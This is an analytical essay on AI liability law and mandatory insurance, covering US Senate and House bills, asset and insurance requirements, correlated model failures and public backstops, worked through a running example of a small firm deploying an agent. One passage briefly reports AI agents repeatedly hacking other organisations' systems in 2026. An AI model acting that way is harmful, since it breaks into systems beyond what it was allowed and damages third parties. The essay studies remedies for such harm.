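*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks have both defended the White House's preference for existing liability law over new rules. But few precedents establish how careful a developer has to be. The officials' November advice to ease off applied to regulators' penalties, so it wouldn't prevent victims from suing, but it also wouldn't help them collect from a deployer with no money.

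Several proposals in Congress would go further, but none had become law by early December 2026. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse.

The most detailed proposal is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. It would make developers liable for careless design and inadequate warnings, and strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects. It would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. A dental practice that lost $5 million because of a defective AI tool might then recover far more than a year's fees.

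Under the bill, if a developer is insolvent, a court can make the deployer pay in its place. This gives a rich deployer a useful reason to be cautious about buying from a financially weak developer. But if the deployer can't pay, the developer doesn't have to pay in its place. Where both are at fault, each is liable only for the harm its own conduct caused, so the deployer's portion could still go unpaid.

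Deployers are liable in their own right only if they substantially modify an AI system or deliberately misuse it. The $2 million firm does neither when it runs its agent unchecked. Its victims would probably have to sue under state negligence law and then collect what they could from the firm's $2 million.

Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes another Senate bill with similar rules for developers and deployers, plus a duty of care for chatbots. It would make both parties jointly and severally liable when both had contributed to the harm. Under the usual form of joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full amount from either party, and the one that pays has to try to recover the other's share. If the deployer had no assets, the developer could end up paying the whole $50 million, so it would have some reason to find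 out how its customers used the agent.

A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Product Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) also allows joint and several liability for developers, distributors and deployers, and bases each party's share on its contribution to the harm. It would void business contracts that pass a frontier developer's liability on to others. Without such a rule, a developer might require a startup to promise to cover the developer's losses. A startup with $2 million could pay very little of a large loss, but the promise could bankrupt it even if it had been careful. But joint and several liability doesn't get victims any more money if the developer did nothing wrong.

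In the autumn of 2026, after AI agents repeatedly hacked into other organisations' systems, Hawley announced an anti-hacking bill. It would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy then introduced legislation that would impose both civil and criminal liability, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

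A founder with no money can still go to prison. Much like survival value, the threat of criminal liability gives the founder something to lose besides the firm's assets. But it would be hard to use against ordinary carelessness. At a Senate hearing on September 30, the law professor Paul Ohm warned that some hacking laws require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote with human hackers in mind. Ohm urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

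Representative Lori Trahan released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft on October 7, according to Targeted News Service. The draft focuses on developers and would make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This would help third parties harmed by the agent of a deployer that cannot pay, provided the developer has more money, as it often would. Whether it also gave developers more reason to care about their customers' precautions would depend on whether they had to pay for their customers' mistakes or only for their own.

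Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that relies less on damages. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes its terms as of September, before the senators had published any text. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe. The bill would also override state AI laws. The power to block a release works just as well on a company with no assets, because the government uses it before anyone has been hurt. But the bill would apply only to developers of a few very capable models, so the $2 million firm could still skip checks when running a model the government had allowed.

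## Mandatory insurance and minimum assets

The law could bar the $2 million firm from running its agent until it can pay for a failure. A minimum asset requirement makes a firm hold a set sum, or post a bond, before it may operate. Mandatory liability insurance makes it buy coverage for harm to others. Rules like these can work, as when Texas reduced its oil industry's pollution by requiring bonds, but they can also keep out firms that would have done more good than harm.

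### What each rule does to the small firm

Suppose the law required $50 million of cover and insurers charged exactly what they expected to pay out. The small firm's premium would be $1 million a year without human checks and $250,000 with them. The firm would lose $300,000 a year on an unchecked agent but earn $150,000 a year on a checked one, so it would pay for checks and deploy the agent, which is the best choice for society.

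Mandatory insurance works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm uses checks. A fully insured firm loses nothing when its agent fails, so once it has paid the premium, it can save $300,000 by dropping the checks. An insurer that can't see the checks will expect this and charge $1 million. The agent is worth only $700,000 to the firm, so the firm gives it up.

| Rule | What the $2 million firm does | Society's yearly gain |
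| --- | --- | --- |
| No requirement | Deploys without checks | −$300,000 |
| $50 million of cover, insurer sees the checks | Deploys with checks | $150,000 |
| $50 million of cover, insurer can't see the checks | Does not deploy | $0 |
| $20 million of assets | May not deploy | $0 |

Even when the insurer can't see the checks, mandatory insurance is $300,000 a year better than no rule, because it stops an agent that does more harm than good. But society loses the $150,000 a year that a checked agent would have provided.

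If firms must hold at least $20 million in assets, each has enough to lose that paying for checks is worthwhile, so nobody has to inspect the firms. But the small firm could then operate only if investors put in another $18 million. If keeping that money idle cost them 1% a year, they would lose $180,000 a year, more than society gains from the agent. Insurance is much cheaper than separate reserves because an insurer can use the same capital to back many firms at once.

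Shavell proves that the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe care. When they can't, either may be better. The premium can weaken a firm's incentives by leaving it with less to lose. For example, a firm with $20.1 million has just enough to make checks worthwhile. Under most of the laws Shavell examined, a firm's own assets count towards the required sum, so this firm would need about $30 million of cover. Even at the lower price, the premium would be about $150,000. That would leave the firm with $19.95 million to lose, too little to make checks worthwhile. An insurer that couldn't observe the checks would therefore charge the higher price, and the firm would give up an agent that it would have run safely under the asset rule.

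Shavell also shows that an asset requirement should be lower than the harm a firm could do. A firm with $49 million in assets makes almost the right choices about a risk of causing $50 million in harm. Letting it operate does very little damage, and excluding it might deprive society of a valuable firm.

A startup might struggle to pay the premium. Shavell expects firms to borrow against future earnings if they need to, but a lender may doubt the future earnings of an agent that nobody has bought yet. Real insurers must also pay for staff, inspections and capital. If those costs exceeded $150,000 a year for each small firm, the agent would no longer be worth deploying.

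### Smaller accidents and shortages of cash

The case for setting the requirement below the harm assumes that care makes accidents less likely. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, adapt the model to precautions that make accidents less harmful. Such a precaution is worthwhile for owners only if their assets are at least *h + x/p*, where *h* is the harm that remains after the precaution, *x* is its cost and *p* is the chance of an accident.

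For the spending limit that cut the harm from a failure to $10 million, this again comes to $15 million. A regulator who saw careful firms causing $10 million of harm might set the asset requirement at $10 million. That would admit firms with $12 million in assets, which would skip the limit and cause $50 million of harm. Kim and Koh find that if careless firms do enough damage, the best rule excludes every firm that would skip the precaution.

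They also find that society does better if firms can meet the requirement with insurance. But their model assumes that the insurer pays a fixed sum after an accident, and that an owner who has limited the damage keeps whatever is left after compensating the victims. An ordinary liability policy pays only for the victims' losses, so a fully insured owner gains nothing by limiting the damage unless the insurer notices the precaution and lowers the premium.

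Evans and Gilpatric prefer asset requirements to mandatory insurance, even if insurers can observe care perfectly. They think carelessness often comes from financial distress, and that insurance merely delays the cost of accidents. Trout disagrees for three reasons. First, an asset requirement can cause distress, since a firm with $21 million under a $20 million rule would have to close after losing just over $1 million. Second, insurance makes the firm pay part of the cost of a future accident in advance, through premiums. Third, besides setting prices, insurers can write safety rules or refuse cover.

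The running example supports Trout, provided the insurer can see the checks. A firm desperate for cash would save $300,000 by dropping the checks, but its premium would rise by $750,000, so even an owner who cared only about surviving the year would keep them. However, the checks and insurance together cost $550,000, more than a quarter of the small firm's assets, and the firm may have to pay much of that before customers start paying for the agent.

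*Mandatory Residual Tort Liability Insurance and Compensation Reserves* (Seshimo, 2024) proposes combining the two approaches. Compulsory insurance would pay only after a company had used up all its own assets. In Seshimo's model, companies respond by raising money from shareholders until their reserves cover the largest liability they expect. Owners would then have a lot to lose, but few startups could raise a $50 million reserve for one agent.

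### Whether insurers would reduce harm

Insurance creates moral hazard, so compulsory cover makes deployers safer only if insurers do enough to offset it. LawAI, a think tank, points out that insurers have an incentive to do so, because they can win customers by reducing their risks and charging them less, and because they profit from any accident their customers avoid after buying a policy. According to Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, American fire insurers funded Underwriters' Laboratories to test electrical products, and car insurers set up an institute in 1959 that rates how well cars protect people in crashes.

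An insurer's premium can also correct for an owner's mistaken beliefs. If checks cut the premium by $750,000, overconfident founders will buy them even if they don't believe the insurer's figures.

Some of insurers' usual methods work badly on firms with few assets. A deductible makes the customer pay the first part of any loss, but the small firm can pay at most $2 million, which is all it had to lose without insurance. Insurers can also make checks a condition of the policy and refuse to pay if the firm skipped them. But the small firm could then buy the policy at the $250,000 price, skip the checks and still risk only its own $2 million, and the victims of a failure would again go mostly unpaid. So the insurer has to find out before an accident whether the firm is doing the checks.

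Some insurers have started to check their customers' safety practices. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells cover for AI agents, requires customers to meet a safety standard and has outsiders test them every quarter. That seems a reasonable start, though a deployer could dismiss its reviewers the day after a test. An insurer with continuous access to the agent's records would notice this sooner than one that relied on quarterly tests.

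Most insurers know much less. In a 2025 survey of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, participants said insurers collect little information about how their customers use AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls this the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI. Losses also vary enormously. A mistake by Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

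Suppose an insurer can't tell which deployers use checks, guesses that half of them do, and charges them all $625,000 a year. A firm with checks would then lose $225,000 a year, while a firm without them would make $75,000. Firms with checks would drop them or leave the business. The insurer would be left with only customers without checks, each costing it $1 million a year, and would have to raise its price until they left too.

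### One flaw and a thousand claims

Insurers also rely on accidents being mostly unrelated. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms like the small one, all using checks, and collects $250 million a year in premiums. If the firms' failures are unrelated, the insurer can expect five a year, and there will be more than twelve only about once in 500 years. With $600 million available, it could pay every claim in almost any year.

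But if all 1,000 firms run the same AI model, one flaw could make all their agents fail together. Suppose this has a 0.5% chance of happening each year and no agent fails in any other way. The insurer's average cost is still $250 million a year, but a failure would require it to pay $50 billion at once, equal to 200 years of premiums. One supplier's mistake can disable computers at many businesses at the same time, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024.

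An insurer in this position is itself judgment-proof. Its owners could collect premiums for many years and would lose only the company's money when the flaw appeared, so they would have little reason to look for it. An insurer that set aside enough money would have to charge more and might lose customers to less cautious competitors.

Regulators try to prevent this by testing insurers' finances. Trout notes that European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence. In this example, the shared flaw has a 99.5% chance of causing no losses in a given year. An insurer could therefore barely meet the standard without setting anything aside for the flaw.

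Insurers could limit how many of their customers use the same model, but customers have only a handful of leading models to choose from. Checks by each deployer's own staff may help more, since reviewers at different firms won't all miss the same mistake. A policy that gave a discount for replacing those staff with one popular automatic reviewer could lead more firms to miss the same mistake.

### A narrow mandate

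Trout would make insurance compulsory only for the few companies that build the most advanced AI, and only for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer would cover all these companies, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). It wouldn't need to underprice risks to win business, as competing insurers sometimes do. It would also keep more of the benefit from paying for safety research, because it would bear the losses of the whole industry.

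Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. A captive brings in no outside scrutiny, and its money comes from the company it insures. Allen writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting one up.

Trout works for AIUC, but the company didn't pay for the research. The proposal would not obviously benefit AIUC, because a mutual owned by the developers would take the largest customers for this kind of cover.

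Premiums alone would probably do little to restrain these developers. In the earlier example, tests that lower the chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point cost a developer $15 billion through delay. If the developer had $20 billion of cover, the tests would reduce its fair premium by $100 million. With $1 trillion of cover, the reduction would still be only $5 billion. Trout accepts that fair premiums can't correct the pressure to be first, and expects insurers to set a minimum safety standard instead. Insurers' main power would be to refuse cover, which would stop a developer from operating if insurance were mandatory.

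A mutual insurer might hesitate to use that power against one of its owners unless a regulator backed it, as one did for the nuclear industry's own inspectors.

Cyber insurance gives more reason for doubt. In 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that it had largely failed to make companies more secure. According to Allen's summary of their work, insurers competed by lowering prices and covering more kinds of loss, asked shallow questions about security and enforced their conditions inconsistently. Insurers also routinely reimbursed customers who paid ransoms to hackers, which arguably helped finance further attacks.

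*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* takes a more favourable view, on the grounds that customers must answer long questionnaires about their security and pay less if they have good safeguards. Both accounts could be true, because a questionnaire can improve a company's written policies without anyone checking whether its staff follow them.

Trout's proposal avoids some of these problems. A single insurer wouldn't have to cut prices to win customers, and it could get to know five developers far better than a cyber insurer knows thousands of small businesses. But it would have less evidence for estimating losses. LawAI notes that early cyber insurers struggled to estimate theirs because companies kept attacks quiet and mostly didn't have to report them. Those insurers at least had customers who suffered attacks, whereas an insurer of AI catastrophes may see no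 claims for years and then face one that it can't pay.

### What deployers could buy in late 2026

If a law required insurance that nobody sold, only firms rich enough to insure themselves could operate, so the law would have the same effect as an asset requirement. In 2026 many American insurers were withdrawing cover for AI. More than 60 groups of insurers had asked state regulators to let them exclude AI from their policies, and the regulators had approved over 80% of such requests, according to Allen. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a deployer could lose its cover if a victim merely accused it of using AI.

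Some insurers wanted the option of an exclusion without necessarily using it. AIG, for example, requested one but said it had no current plans to apply it. In July the company that drafts standard policy terms for American insurers confirmed it was working on exclusions specifically for AI agents.

Many existing policies don't mention AI, and Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that this could lead to disputes over claims. A July 2026 report by AIUC and others, including researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from policies that don't mention AI. Nobody had priced that risk. A mandate would therefore have to require explicit cover for AI, or a deployer could comply with a policy that turned out not to pay.

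Explicit AI cover was available in small amounts. Armilla offered up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. The small firm in the running example would need the largest of these policies to cover a single agent. The insurer AXA XL covered companies that developed or deployed their own generative AI models, but excluded those that only used another company's service, as most small deployers do.

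Developers could not buy nearly enough insurance to cover a catastrophe. In October 2025, OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks. That is 1.5% of the $20 billion that Trout used to test developers' ability to pay.

Businesses said they wanted AI insurance, but perhaps not at its likely price. In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90% saw a need for it, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more to add generative AI to their policies. For a firm that pays $20,000 a year for insurance, 10% is $2,000, while full cover for the agent in the running example would cost at least $250,000. *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance* (Snape, 2026) reports that Neil Kessler, who runs the insurance distributor CRC Specialty, thinks businesses recognise the risk but will be harder to persuade once they discuss budgets. Firms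 with few assets may never be persuaded, since insurance would mostly protect other people.

### The CSIS proposals

Allen's paper, which the Washington think tank CSIS published in September 2026, proposes four ways to make AI easier to insure. The most useful is probably a national database of AI incidents, modeled on a scheme in which American pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses. That scheme removes names from the reports and gives those who file them some protection from penalties. Allen would let companies report routine AI incidents voluntarily but require reports of severe ones in health care and critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff also want compulsory reporting.

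Insurers could learn much faster from near misses than from disasters. With 50 near misses for every severe failure, as in the previous section, 100 deployers would have about 100 near misses a year without checks and about 25 with them. An insurer could see that difference within a year. But anonymous reports would show only that checks reduce accidents, so the insurer would still have to find out which customers used checks.

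Allen also proposes a joint federal and state group to examine insurers' AI exclusions, a government backstop for the largest losses, and a system of licensed private inspectors. The inspectors would check AI systems against safety standards, and companies that passed would receive some legal benefit. Fathom, the nonprofit that paid for Allen's research, invented this inspection scheme, so Allen's recommendation of it is not entirely independent.

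The idea is already becoming law. Connecticut will license up to five inspection bodies in a pilot that begins in July 2027, and courts there will give weight to their findings. A bill in Ohio would go further by requiring courts to presume that an inspected company was not liable for the risks the inspectors had examined. A victim could overcome that presumption only with strong evidence of deliberate misconduct or deception.

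This protection would attract deployers that already use checks without persuading others to start. The $2 million firm has too little to lose to pay for checks just to avoid liability. The $2 billion firm already uses checks, so it would save the $250,000 a year it still expects to pay, and its victims would bear that loss instead. Inspections would improve safety more if they helped insurers set prices under a mandate.

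Gabriel Weil objects that companies would shop around for lenient inspectors, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that governments would license the inspectors, and that the state bills bar inspectors from owning shares in the companies they inspect. Those rules should help, but inspectors who depended on developers for fees would still have a reason to please them. An insurer has a better reason to be strict because its own money is at risk.

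### Nuclear plants, self-driving cars and legal advice

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory insurance modeled on that for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large American reactor must buy private insurance, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute up to roughly $160 million for each reactor it owns. Together these payments come to about $16 billion. The Act caps the industry's liability at that amount, and Congress would have to decide how to pay for anything more.

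The first layer of nuclear insurance gives each operator a direct reason to be careful, because private insurers charge according to risk. Under the second layer, each operator pays the same for an accident at a rival's plant as for one at its own, so this layer mainly encourages operators to watch one another. An operator also stands to lose a very expensive plant in an accident, whereas an AI developer whose model causes a disaster might keep all its computers, though it would perhaps have few customers left.

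Allen doubts that the nuclear insurance system would transfer easily to AI. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites and under a single regulator. AI models run inside millions of business processes, and one flaw could cause losses in thousands of places. This is a strong objection to requiring nuclear-style insurance for every deployer, but it matters less for Trout's proposal because only a few companies build the most advanced models. Even so, a single flaw in one of those models could produce claims worldwide.

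California has a simpler rule for self-driving cars. A company that wants to test them on public roads must show that it could pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or its own resources. That sum would cover most crashes, because one car can hurt only a limited number of people. But the prospect of paying $5 million could hardly have affected how a company as well funded as Cruise behaved, and losing its permits cost Cruise far more.

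For the agent in the running example, a $5 million requirement would be much too small. Checks would reduce the small firm's expected cost by 1.5% of $5 million, or $75,000 a year, only a quarter of what the checks cost. A similar rule for AI agents would have to reflect the harm an agent could do, and software can harm far more people than a car can.

For AI legal advice, Amir and colleagues suggest that insurers charge providers according to how well their systems perform, and pay users fixed compensation without a lawsuit. They leave open whether the insurance should be compulsory, and there is no long-running mandate in this field to learn from. Frequent small mistakes would soon give an insurer useful evidence, but not about rare systematic errors.

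The victims of bad AI legal advice are mostly the provider's own customers. Shavell thinks financial requirements tend to be undesirable when a firm harms its customers, because they can consider the danger when deciding what to buy. But Amir and colleagues argue that people who can't afford a lawyer are in no position to judge legal advice. If so, the case for compulsory insurance is stronger for AI legal advice than for most consumer products. The insurance would have to pay users even when the provider wasn't liable, because many providers disclaim responsibility in their terms of service.

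### Room for small experiments

A requirement designed for a $50 million risk would stop many trials that could never do that much harm. One solution is to reduce the requirement in proportion to the possible harm. If a firm ran the agent at a tenth of the scale, a failure would do $5 million of harm and checks would cost $30,000. An asset requirement of $2 million, which the small firm could meet, would then be enough to make checks break even. The fair price of insurance for a checked agent would also fall, to $25,000 a year.

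The law could also exempt any trial that couldn't cause more harm than the firm could pay for. Limits on the number of users, the money an agent can move and the systems it can enter might keep the worst possible failure below $2 million. The small firm would then have the right incentives without insurance. This would work even if many startups used the same flawed model, because each could pay for its own share of the harm. A developer that ran the model on its own servers could enforce some of the limits.

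Such an exemption would have to depend on each firm's assets. If the law exempted every trial that could do less than $5 million of harm, an owner could set up ten companies with no money and run a trial in each. The exemption would also need reliable limits on the harm a trial could do. A cap on payments is easy to enforce, but nobody can be sure how much damage bad medical advice might do to a hundred users.

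Someone else would have to share the risk of larger trials. The table shows who would pay after a $50 million failure by the small firm, and how much the firm would save each year by using checks that cost $300,000. The insurer is assumed to be able to see the checks in every case except the pool.

| Arrangement | Who pays for the failure | Firm's yearly saving from checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5 million of assets and cover | Firm and insurer pay $5 million; victims bear $45 million | $75,000 |
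| $10 million of assets and cover, with a free public backstop | Firm and insurer pay $10 million; taxpayers pay $40 million | $150,000 |
| $30 million of assets and cover, with a free public backstop | Firm and insurer pay $30 million; taxpayers pay $20 million | $450,000 |
| Pool of 100 firms with equal contributions | The pool pays $50 million | $7,500 |
| Full insurance | Insurer pays $50 million | $750,000 |

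A pool could help startups that no insurer would cover individually. But if 100 firms contributed equally, each would get only a hundredth of the benefit of its own checks, so the pool would need to inspect its members, as rivals who shared liability would inspect each other. If all 100 used checks and paid $250,000 a year, the pool would collect $25 million in its first year, with a 39% chance of at least one $50 million failure in that time. It would need a loan or an outside insurer until it had built up reserves.

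A public backstop would make insurance cheaper, but a generous one could remove the incentive the mandate gives firms to buy checks. If the government paid for all losses above $10 million, checks would save the firm less than they cost. If it paid only for losses above $30 million, the firm would buy the checks, and the backstop would cost taxpayers an expected $100,000 a year. That might be worth paying for a trial that taught other firms something valuable.

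The AIUC report suggests a government backstop that starts much higher. Private insurance would pay the first $500 million or so, an industry fund would pay the next tens of billions, and the government would pay only for losses beyond that. No public money would go toward an isolated $50 million failure, so deployers would still have a reason to use checks. Public money would help cover the losses when a shared flaw made a thousand agents fail together.

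Such a backstop would give insurers less reason to look for shared flaws, because they would expect the government to pay for the losses. Allen's claim that it would cost nothing if it was never needed overlooks this effect. Trout cites evidence that the American terrorism insurance programme has made insurers less careful, although it also got them to offer more cover. That programme expires in 2027, and FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, wants Congress to use its renewal to create a similar one for cyber losses. The government would recover its costs later, so taxpayers would pay almost nothing. But if it recovered them through equal charges on everyone, careful companies would pay for careless ones.

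Any backstop also needs a precise definition of the event that triggers it. After a 2017 cyberattack, the drug company Merck spent years in court over whether its insurers could treat the attack as an act of war and refuse to pay about $1.4 billion. Victims of an AI failure would face a similar wait if nobody had defined in advance what counts as a single failure of a model.

AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* discusses catastrophe bonds, which pass extreme risks to investors. An insurer might sell $1 billion of bonds and keep the money in safe assets. Investors would get their money back with interest unless a catastrophe happened, in which case the insurer would use the money to pay claims. With a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year, investors would expect to lose $5 million a year and would want at least that much in extra interest.

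Investors in catastrophe bonds would put up the money before any accident, so they could not turn out to be judgment-proof. If they charged riskier companies more, a developer covered by these bonds would have a reason to be careful. But investors have very little past data for judging the risk, according to AI Frontiers, and someone who owns a small part of many bonds won't spend much time inspecting one developer. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane rarely brings down the stock market. An AI catastrophe might well do so, and investors would want extra interest for that risk.
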